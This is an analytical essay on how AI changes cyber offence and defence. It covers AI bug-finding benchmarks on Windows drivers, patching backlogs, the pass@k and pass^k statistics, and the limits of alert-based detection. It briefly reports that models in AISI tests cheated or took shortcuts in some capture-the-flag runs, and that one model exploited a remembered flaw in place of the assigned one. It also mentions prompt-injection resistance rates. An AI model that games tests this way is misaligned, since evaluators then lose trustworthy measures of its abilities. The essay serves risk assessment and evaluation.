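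The theorem is weaker evidence than this suggests. It rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or show that any given program has endless flaws. Still, a defender would be unwise to plan on finding every bug.

### What more tokens buy

Unlike fuzzers, language models can read code, pick out a function that might have a bug and write a short program to check. So there's no obvious reason why the resources they need to find more bugs should grow in the same way.

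The most useful evidence so far comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave AI agents 12 components from the core of Windows, which Microsoft distributes only as compiled code, and asked for every bug that could crash the system, without hinting where to look. The agents had a disassembler, which turns compiled code into a more readable form, and a test machine that they could crash as often as they liked. Each agent could write up to 3 million tokens per component. A separate system then reran every reported crash on fresh machines, and a language model rejected duplicates and wrong explanations.

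Seven models found 248 bugs, counting a bug once for each model that found it. The model fees were about $26,000. The table shows how many new bugs three of the models found in each successive million tokens per component.

| Model | First million | Second million | Third million | Model fees per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | $37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | $11 |

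None of the models fits Böhme and Falk's law very well. Under that law, the third million should yield a bit under 60% as many bugs as the second. The yields for Grok and DeepSeek fell faster than that. GPT-6 Sol should have found about 13 bugs in the third million but found 43.

Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per component in this comparison, so the jump to 43 could partly be luck. They repeated the test with GPT-6 Sol up to 2 million tokens, using three disassemblers. With the disassembler from the main test, the model found about half as many new bugs in the second million tokens as in the first, but with the other two it found roughly as many. This suggests that a strong model with good tools can keep finding new bugs for a while without slowing much, though 2 or 3 million tokens is a short run compared with the months that fuzzers run.

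An agent may keep finding new bugs for longer than a fuzzer because it can use what it has learned about a program, whereas a fuzzer mostly keeps sampling from the same pool of inputs. But a model may keep submitting reports after it has mostly stopped finding new bugs. Grok submitted 12 reports in its last million tokens, and only one was a new bug. If Kim and colleagues hadn't rerun the crashes, Grok would have appeared to be making steady progress.

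Extra tokens may help less when a flaw doesn't cause a crash. A business-logic flaw is a mistake in a program's rules, such as letting one customer open another's invoice, and the program runs normally when someone exploits it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested AI agents on flaws like these, then gave them larger budgets on ten tasks. The agents succeeded in 8 of 160 attempts, and five of those successes came within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. The numbers are small and safety filters blocked 21 of the attempts, but the larger budgets evidently helped little.

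The Windows test also gives a rough idea of how much a maker's inside knowledge helps in finding bugs. When Kim and colleagues removed the symbols, which are the original names of functions and data, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer bugs. Removing the disassembler reduced the number by 67%. Each figure comes from a single run and is fairly uncertain. Microsoft makes these symbols available to outsiders, so they don't give it an advantage here. But a company that keeps both names and source code private probably makes an attacker's search noticeably harder.

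### Reading the code and missing the bug

Kim and colleagues also had a partial list of the bugs in the software they tested, which testers rarely have. They used a version of Windows from December 2025 and identified 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed over the next nine months. The seven models together had found 58 of these, so a company that ran all seven and then stopped looking would have missed the other 170.

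The models also missed bugs in code they had inspected. Kim and colleagues counted 110 findings that still crashed Windows nine months later. For 77 of them, at least one other model had inspected the same function by the same point in its own search but never reported a bug there. In one case, all six other models had looked at the function early on, but only GLM 5.3, which found just 13 bugs in total, identified the flaw.

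The amount of code an agent has read is a poor measure of its progress. Across all the searches, the number of functions inspected had almost no correlation with the number of bugs found, and the number of experiments correlated only weakly with it.

Kim and colleagues found no security fixes to the Windows licensing driver in those nine months, and the models found only one bug in it. The driver may have few bugs left, or nobody may have looked in the right way. The counts alone are not enough to tell which.

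### When two searchers find the same bug

Brian's search protects against Paddy only if they find the same bugs. When such collisions are common, a defender who searches first and patches quickly can remove most of the bugs an attacker would find, but when they are rare, most of those bugs survive even a very large search.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest a low rate of overlap between searches, at least for the bugs that remained. The 110 surviving findings came from 70 separate defects, and only 16 of those turned up in more than one model's search. Repeat searches by the same model often differed too. Further runs of GPT-6 Sol found another 76 surviving defects, 58 of which each appeared in only one run.

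The Good-Turing method gives a crude estimate of the chance that the next finding would be a new defect. Of the 110 findings, 54 were of defects found only once, so if each finding counts as a draw, that chance is about 54 in 110, or roughly half. The models aren't random samples from one process, so this figure shouldn't be taken too literally, but the search doesn't look nearly finished.

By contrast, Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux kernel security, wrote in a message quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) that his team had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He says that most are now correct and that duplicates, which never happened before, arrive daily. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*,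 several researchers often report the same bug on the same day.

Both accounts can be right. Many people are searching Linux at once, so even a modest chance that any two will find the same bug produces many duplicates. They also tend to use the same few tools and find the easiest bugs first. Kim and colleagues' figures, by contrast, leave out bugs whose crashes stopped reproducing within nine months, the ones someone else was most likely to have found.

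Whoever supplied Microsoft's fixes seems to have found many of the excluded bugs too. Of the 248 original findings, 138 no longer crashed the newer version of Windows. The overlap was greatest for the most dangerous findings. Of the 64 that might let an attacker take control or gain extra privileges, only ten still worked. For 48 of the other 54, Microsoft had fixed the exact defect the model reported. Some of these findings may have been recalled rather than discovered, since a few models could have seen a fix during training. Kim and colleagues count 27 of the 248 as possible cases.

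A defender who runs a popular model can expect to remove many of the bugs that an attacker with a similar model would find first, but not the harder ones. Keeping bugs secret is also less useful when several people find the same ones. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Torvalds considers bugs found by AI tools "pretty much by definition not secret". If several honest researchers can find the same flaw on the same day, it's reasonable to assume that an attacker can too, so fixing the flaw quickly matters more than who found it.

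### Whether patching keeps up

Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that it would start filtering them out. Open-source maintainers are now close to that position. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the company's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview, says that the limit used to be how fast anyone could find vulnerabilities and is now how fast people can verify, report and patch them. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

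Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows how the numbers shrink at each stage from discovery to patching. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629. Anthropic reported some findings without outside review, at the maintainers' request.

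That is about 12% of the reported findings. The share should rise, because many reports are recent and maintainers sometimes fix a bug without announcing it. But patching was clearly slower than finding. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) cites dashboard totals of 26,153 candidates and 421 patches about five months into the project. By November, the dashboard listed nearly 12,000 more candidates and about 200 more patches.

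Not all of the unpatched findings are dangerous. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of findings as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Five reports about curl, a widely used download tool, yielded one confirmed vulnerability. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if it duplicates a known bug or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) describes as odd the fact that almost nothing had been patched and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details.

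Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because the company discovered that many of its bug reports duplicated one another. Garrity found another 18 cases in which maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic told them about it. The earlier patches were good for users, but somebody still spent time confirming and writing up problems that no longer existed.

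Patching goes much faster when the people looking for vulnerabilities own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this largely to companies fixing their own software. Open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who have to understand a stranger's report before they can act on it. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's count of 629 doesn't measure installation.

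## Repeated attempts and pass@k

An attacker who can tell that an attempt failed can try again, so even a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be dangerous. AI developers and government testers account for repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. But an attacker benefits from k attempts only if they can recognise the one that worked and the target lets them keep trying.

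### Calculating pass@k

Testers could measure pass@12 by running a model 12 times and noting whether any run succeeded, but a single yes or no is a very noisy result. They get a better estimate by running the model more than 12 times and working out how often a random selection of 12 runs would include a success. If c out of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the share of those selections that contain only failures.

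Suppose 2 of 16 runs succeed. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 of the 16 runs, and 91 of those choices contain only failures, so pass@12 is 1 − 91/1,820, or 0.95.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, because it averages over all selections of 12 runs and each selection is a fair sample of 12 attempts. Treating the observed success rate of 2/16 as the true one is simpler and gives 1 − (14/16)¹² = 0.80, but that method underestimates on average. The unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single task. With one success instead of two, it would have been 0.75, and with none it would have been zero.

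### The same attempts from the defender's side

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the defender blocks 99% of attempts on average.

The defender's figure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time, and estimates it as C(c, k) / C(n, k). Here the defender succeeds by blocking an attempt, so the attacker's pass@k and the defender's pass^k always add up to 1.

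OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the defender's version in a safety test where an automated attacker tries repeatedly to get harmful help from the model, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Another test in the report measures the average result per attempt for prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, this would raise the chance of withstanding 100 of them from about 2% to 81%.

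### Unequal targets and linked attempts

These calculations assume that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one target in ten has a weakness that each attempt has a 10% chance of finding, and that attempts on the other nine always fail. The average success rate is still 1%, but a hundred attempts on each target will almost certainly break into only the weak one. The average pass@100 is therefore about 10% instead of 63%, and the defenders' average pass^100 is about 90% instead of 37%.

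An attacker who doesn't care which target they get into can avoid this problem by making one attempt on each of 100 random targets. Each attempt then has an independent 1% chance of success, and the probability of at least one success returns to 63%. Unequal difficulty therefore protects most organisations from an attacker who has singled them out, but it does little to stop one who is looking for any victim.

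Real tasks vary a lot in difficulty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 51.70% of its attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved practically every task at least once in 20 attempts, and it would have had about a two-in-a-million chance of solving any given task all 20 times. In fact, it solved 10.93% of tasks every time and 89.35% at least once, which left 10.65% that it never solved.

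Attempts can also share a cause of success or failure. If blocking all 100 attempts depends on a single detection rule that has a 99% chance of working, the defender blocks everything 99% of the time, instead of 37% if the attempts were independent, but every attempt gets through the other 1% of the time.

Dependence between attempts can help the attacker too. Suppose exactly one of 100 possible approaches works. An attacker who picks an approach at random each time has a 63% chance of finding it within 100 attempts, while one who never repeats a failed approach is certain to find it. But the attacker has to know that an approach failed before ruling it out.

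### When the attacker can't recognise a success

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts works, even if the failed attempts look just as convincing. Testers know which attempt worked because they have the answer or a reliable check, but an attacker needs their own way to verify the results.

Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time, and a verifier accepts every real success but also 1% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are real successes and 99 are failures that the verifier accepts. The first attempt it accepts is therefore a real success only about half the time. More attempts on a single task don't change this, because they produce real and false successes in the same proportion.

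If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the verifier approves a failure with probability f, the chance that an approved attempt actually succeeded is p / (p + (1 − p)f). The table shows this chance for different values of p and f.

| Success rate per attempt | No verifier | Approves 10% of failures | Approves 1% of failures | Approves 0.1% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
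| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

An attacker can mostly trust a verifier's approvals only if the share of failed attempts it approves is well below the model's success rate. Harder tasks therefore need better verifiers, because the model succeeds less often. If a verifier misses half of the real successes, the attacker just needs about twice as many attempts and has to sort through about twice as many false approvals.

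Without a verifier, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts still has a 63% chance of producing at least one that works, but picking an attempt at random gives only a 1% chance of choosing one that works. Taking the most common answer improves on this only when the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely at a 1% success rate.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of imperfect verifiers on simple programming tasks. They had models write many solutions to each task, used the original tests from two benchmarks as the verifier, and then checked the solutions that passed against a larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more faulty solutions that passed the original tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some of them couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o,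 a stronger model of the time.

The share of approved solutions that were faulty also rose as the models made more attempts, because the tasks weren't equally hard. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later attempts all went to hard tasks, where approved solutions were more often faulty. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

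How much this matters depends on the consequences of acting on a false success. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a faulty solution at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best policy for all four models they compared was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even if computing was free. With that penalty, acting on an approved attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being correct. An attacker working on a private copy of a program loses a few minutes to a false success, but on a live network the same mistake might alert the defender.

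### One chance or many

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Boyi Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) separates targets that allow repeated attempts from those that don't. In what the paper calls a non-stateful environment, such as a program being analysed on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can restore or copy the target, so a failed attempt leaves no trace. A stateful environment changes after each attempt, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords.

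Wei and colleagues score resettable environments by pass@k, because an attacker can keep trying until something works. For stateful environments they use pass@1, because they assume the attacker gets one chance and can only practise beforehand. That assumption is a simplification. A login page usually allows a few mistakes, and the attacker may have other accounts to try, though sometimes one failed attempt ends the whole campaign.

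Wei and colleagues then tested how much a small budget could improve an agent. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a freely available model, capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The main test had 36 tasks from a competition for high-school students, and the basic agent solved 58% of them on one attempt. With eight hours on an H100, a chip for running AI models, they raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks. The computing cost less than $36.

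The improvement comes partly from a change in scoring, because the baseline allows one attempt while the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts worked. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker who can reset the target, but the agent didn't necessarily become 40% better at a single attempt. An attacker with only one chance could improve the agent beforehand by training it on its own successes or reorganising how it works. Wei and colleagues found that these methods usually need more computing than a small budget allows.

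The most effective method was to have the model revise the prompt after each failure, using the record of that attempt and its own earlier revisions. This added only one step per attempt and solved more tasks than repeating the same prompt.

An attacker who only resamples uses just the fact that an attempt failed, while one who revises the prompt also uses the record of what happened. Revising the prompt this way makes the attempts dependent, so the estimator above doesn't apply, and Wei and colleagues instead counted the share of tasks that the agent solved within k attempts. They conclude that pass@k from plain resampling can understate the threat. This seems right for any attacker who gets useful feedback, though the evidence comes from one fairly weak model on 36 easy tasks.

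Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of practice tasks. After five passes through these runs, the model did better on the test tasks at every k. After ten passes, it was more likely to solve a practice task on its first attempt, but its attempts became more alike, so it did worse when it had many attempts. An attacker who gets one attempt might therefore prefer a different version of a model from an attacker who gets a hundred.

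Wei and colleagues also make too strong an assumption when they treat security tasks as having perfect verifiers because a captured flag proves success. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on finding flags and found that they used shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A criminal wouldn't mind a model breaking the rules of a test, but a shortcut through the test software won't exist on a real target, so a flag captured that way doesn't prove that the attack would work there.

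### How many attempts testers count

Wei and colleagues also compared how many attempts (k) earlier evaluations counted. The table gives their values for two research benchmarks and three reports on new models. Two other studies they list, InterCode and EnIGMA, didn't use repeated sampling.

| Evaluation | Attempts counted (k) |
|---|---|
| Cybench benchmark (2024) | 3 |
| NYU CTF benchmark (2024) | 5 |
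| UK and US government institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 10 |
| OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 12, estimated from 16 runs |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 30 |

The choice of k can greatly change the score. A model with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt would score 14% with k = 3 and 79% with k = 30. Wei and colleagues suggest that testers increase the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and report results showing this.

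Even 30 failures in a row can't rule out a serious risk. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 74% chance of failing all 30 attempts, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The choice of k should therefore depend at least as much on how many attempts an attacker can make as on how many the tester can run.

By 2026, some older tests were so easy for the best models that k no longer mattered. Claude Mythos Preview had a pass@1 of 100% on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card. OpenAI retired two of its security tests because its models had nearly mastered them.

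OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra often gives both kinds of figure for harder tests. SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, has ten long attack tasks. The single-attempt figures for SRE-Bench come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model's release.

| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Solved at least once |
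|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 99.2%, in four attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7%, in four attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, CyScenarioBench | 59% | 9 of 10 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, CyScenarioBench | 27% | 6 of 10 tasks |

If every SRE-Bench task had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It actually solved 68.7%, which suggests that it had little chance on many of the tasks it failed and that a few more attempts wouldn't have helped much. The CyScenarioBench totals are harder to interpret because OpenAI's summary of Irregular's results doesn't give the number of attempts.

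Two developers can also report different measures for the same benchmark. On ExploitBench, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. OpenAI scores each flaw on five attempts combined. It gives full marks if any attempt gained full control, and otherwise partial marks for everything the attempts achieved between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% this way. Comparing 54% with 100% would therefore mean comparing an average attempt with the combined results of five. OpenAI also thinks its result may be too high, because the model knew of some old flaws from training. In one case, it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one that it remembered.

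AISI often reports a measure that is closer to reliability than pass@k is. The main measure in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. This is more useful than pass@k for judging an attacker who gets only a few chances. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two models released after that, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did so well that AISI's longest tasks could no longer measure them properly.

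AISI reports how many out of ten attempts succeeded on each of its cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. An early version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A later version completed it in six of ten.

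NIST, the US standards agency, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same range. The model succeeded once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. NIST concluded from the one success that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. One success shows that a model can do something, but an attacker still wouldn't know how likely the next attempt is to work, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

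It's also unclear whether pass@k or pass@1 better describes these results. Li and colleagues note that pass@k becomes unreliable if attempts share data or side effects, so testers need a fresh environment each time. Cyber ranges can therefore be reset, unlike the company networks they imitate. AISI notes that its ranges also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. For an attacker who wants to get into one particular company, Kimi K3's average success rate of one in ten matters more than the fact that it succeeded at all. The average matters less to an attacker who can try many similar companies, because they get a first attempt at each.

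The length of each attempt matters as well as the number of attempts. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the testers doubled the tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test with many short attempts could have missed all of these successes.

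AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. For the same number of tokens, an attacker could make 25 short attempts instead of one long one. If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long attempt. But if the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, its average is also 5%, and 25 short attempts would still solve only 5% of tasks. Testers therefore need to vary both the length and the number of attempts, and to report results for individual tasks as well as the average.

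### Biology, where checking is slow

An attacker can often check an exploit in seconds. Somebody trying to misuse biology may need weeks of laboratory work to check one answer, which costs money and could injure them or attract attention. A high pass@k is therefore much less informative for written biology questions than for exploits.

OpenAI considers hands-on laboratory skill one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. Most of its tests for this level of risk are written questions about laboratory problems. One test has 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. For each question, the model must select every true statement and no false ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%, compared with an average of 22.1% for human experts. However, the testers check answers against a key, which a novice in a laboratory wouldn't have.

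Suppose a model answers a troubleshooting question correctly 20% of the time. If a novice asks it 20 times, there's a 99% chance that at least one answer is right. But a novice who can't judge the answers, and picks one at random, still has only a 20% chance of choosing correctly. Finding a correct answer by testing them in the laboratory would take five experiments on average. At three weeks per experiment, that is 15 weeks for a single problem.

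Multiple-choice questions make pass@k even less useful. Someone guessing randomly among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's ordinary accuracy on it, 63.33%, and an upper limit of 90% that counts every refusal as correct.

Work with several stages is harder still if the only check comes at the end. Suppose each of five stages succeeds half the time. Someone who can check each stage before moving on needs about ten stage attempts. Someone who can check only the finished product needs 32 complete runs on average, or 160 stage attempts, and can't tell from a failed run which stage went wrong. This is roughly in line with OpenAI's view that an attacker would probably need repeated help with troubleshooting over many steps, so one harmful answer that gets past its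 safeguards is less worrying than a long series of them.

Computer models can predict some biological results quickly, but they are imperfect verifiers. OpenAI has retired a DNA-design test that used another AI model's predictions to score the designs. It expected that, as its models improved, it would become harder to tell whether they were getting better at biology or copying the scoring model's mistakes. A person who generated thousands of designs and kept the one with the best predicted score would likewise struggle to tell whether the design was good or the prediction was wrong. OpenAI's newer tests rely more on unpublished laboratory measurements, which are harder to game but require experiments to produce.

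An answer that gets full marks on a test may not work in practice. On one of SecureBio's misuse-related tests, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals produced the first answer to get full credit. SecureBio's expert reviewers still had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability, so it remains uncertain whether it would work.

This is only partly reassuring. An expert can reject many wrong answers by reading them, so pass@k may be a reasonable guide to what an expert could do with a model, even when it overstates the danger from a novice. People also depend less on checking as models get better. If a model is right 90% of the time, a novice can usually follow its first answer. Anthropic already judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it thinks the model can't replace the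 rare experts needed to develop a new one.

Laboratory automation may also make it cheaper to check whether an attempt worked. OpenAI lists such automation among the obstacles it plans to monitor as it prepares for more dangerous models. If automated laboratories ran quick, cheap experiments for people with harmful aims, repeated attempts would become more useful in biology too.

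## Why a missed detection sends no signal

A defender whose monitoring misses an intrusion has nothing to check, unlike someone who can't judge a model's answer about biology but at least knows the answer is there. This is the second premise of the argument about AI and attack, and it follows mostly from how security teams get their data.

### From event to label

Suppose an intruder logs in to a company's network with a stolen password. The login server records the time, the account and the address the login came from, and other software copies this record into a central store with millions of others. Detection rules compare each record with a pattern, such as a login from a country where the account's owner has never worked. If a rule matches, the software raises an alert. An analyst reads the alert, perhaps phones the account's owner, and labels the login as malicious or not.

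Security teams use labeled events to evaluate and improve their detection rules and to train models. But analysts normally look only at events that raised an alert. If no rule matches an intruder's login, the record stays in storage, unlabeled, until the company deletes it.

The login can also go unnoticed at other points. If the server never recorded the login, even a thorough search months later won't find it. If a rule matched but the analyst wrongly closed the alert, the login has the wrong label, and probably nobody will check it.

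### Two companies with the same alerts

Suppose a company records a million events a day, 20 of them malicious. Its detector raises an alert on 80% of the malicious events (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A second company also records a million events a day and has the same false-positive rate, but it has 40 malicious events and a recall of 40%. Both companies get about 16 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so the alert counts don't reveal that the first company misses about 4 malicious events and the second about 24.

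| Per day | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 20 | 40 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| True alerts | 16 | 16 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Missed malicious events | 4 | 24 |

Analysts at each company see 16 true alerts among about a thousand false ones. By investigating them all, they can calculate the precision, which is the share of alerts that concern malicious events. They can't calculate the recall, because that requires knowing how many malicious events are among the roughly 999,000 events that raised no alert.

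If a share π of N events is malicious and the recall is r, the expected number of true alerts is N × π × r. The alert count therefore reflects the product of π and r, but does not determine either one separately. Sixteen true alerts a day could mean 16 malicious events and perfect recall, or 1,600 malicious events and a recall of 1%. Likewise, if true alerts fall by half, there may be fewer attacks, or the attackers may have found a way around the rules.

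### Why most alerts are false

The precision of 1.6% may look like the mark of a bad detector, but it comes mainly from the rarity of malicious events. Axelsson showed this in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the same proportion. He imagined a small site that produces a million records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The chance that an alert is real follows the same formula as the chance that an imperfect verifier's approval is right, with recall added. If f is the false-positive rate, it is

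P(malicious | alert) = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Harmless records outnumber malicious ones by about 50,000 to one, so the share of alerts that are real depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 2% of alerts are real even if recall is perfect. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of alerts are real if recall is perfect, and 58% are real if recall is 70%.

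Axelsson expected operators to stop taking a detector seriously if half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people running power stations, paper mills and ships.

The same arithmetic makes a lack of alerts look reassuring. An event that raises no alert has a 99.9996% chance of being harmless at the first company and a 99.998% chance at the second. If the first company switched its detector off, the chance would still be 99.998%. As Axelsson noted, this probability stays close to 100% whatever the recall, so it gives almost no information about how well the detector works.

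Real alert queues can be even more lopsided. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's systems) that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that failed, and in 49% the rule had correctly matched activity that had a business reason.

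Whether that 49% counts as false positives depends partly on the definition, which may explain why published figures differ so much. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry reports of 40 to 45%. Precision can be measured, but people still have to agree on what counts as a false positive.

### Learning only from what one flags

Computer scientists call this problem apple tasting, after Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner receives apples one at a time and decides whether to taste or discard each one. It finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. For a defender, investigating an event is like tasting an apple, and letting it pass is like discarding one.

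*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much this one-sided feedback can matter. Suppose exactly one of an unlimited number of possible values is malicious, such as the address of an attacker's server. A learner that is always told the right answer misses that address once and then blocks it. With one-sided feedback, the number of mistakes can keep growing with the square root of the number of events. If instead exactly one address is harmless, the learner can flag everything and make only one mistake, because it finds out about the harmless address the first time that address appears.

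Helmbold and colleagues' remedy is to inspect some of the cases that the learner would otherwise pass. Suppose a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses, however long it ran. With one-sided feedback, the learner can limit its expected mistakes over T events to

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The second part comes from a trade-off. If the learner inspects each event it would have passed with probability p, it wastes at most pT inspections. It also needs about 1/p chances, on average, to catch a kind of event it would normally miss, so making M₋ such catches takes up to M₋/p misses. The total, pT + M₋/p, is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives 2√(T × M₋). If the learner never inspects, p is zero and the number of misses has no limit. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that the inspections don't have to be random, although its guarantee also grows roughly as the square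 root of T.

This guarantee isn't much use to the first company. With a million events and four lessons to learn, the best p is 0.2% and the second part of the limit is 4,000 mistakes. A defender who ignored every event would make only 20. The formula gives equal weight to a wasted inspection and a missed intrusion. If a miss counts as much as 1,000 inspections, the best p rises to about 6%, or 63,000 inspections per million events.

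Attackers make the problem harder because they choose how their activity looks. Harris, Podimata and Wu's *Strategic Apple Tasting* studies one-sided feedback when people can alter what they submit, as in lending and hiring. A defender fooled by an intruder lets the event pass and gets no feedback, whereas a lender fooled by an applicant makes the loan and eventually learns whether the applicant repays it.

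### The cost of looking at everything else

At the first company, one in every 250,000 events that raise no alert is malicious. If its analysts inspected a random 1,000 of these events each day, they would roughly double their workload and find a missed attack event about once every 250 days. Analysts doing the same at the second company would find one about every 42 days. It would take most of a year to tell the two companies apart with much confidence. At ten minutes per inspection, 1,000 inspections a day would take about 20 people working full-time.

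Finding nothing wouldn't be very reassuring either. If 1,000 random inspections turn up no malicious events, the usual 95% upper limit on the share of malicious events is about 0.3%. That would still allow about 3,000 misses a day.

Analysts can improve their chances by inspecting events that almost raised an alert. If half of the first company's misses were among the 10,000 highest-scoring of these events, one in 5,000 would be malicious instead of one in 250,000. But analysts would still miss attacks that the detector scored as normal.

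AI might make broader inspection affordable. In Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), having a language model assess an alert cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. At those prices, assessing a million events a day would cost $800 to $9,000 daily. But almost all of those events would still be harmless, so if the model wrongly flagged one harmless event in a thousand, analysts would get about another thousand false alerts a day.

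### Tuning and retraining

Most security teams instead prioritize reducing the number of alerts. They usually do this by adding exclusions to a rule so that it stops firing on accounts or machines that have caused false alarms. The team sees a shorter queue the next morning, but the exclusion may also hide a future attack.

Canale could measure both false alerts and the detection rate because the test network was a simulation in which every attack was known. The simulation was modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The original rules raised 4,310 false alerts a day and detected 69% of attacks. After tuning, they raised 62 a day and detected 60%. A real team would have noticed the drop in false alerts but probably not the drop in detection.

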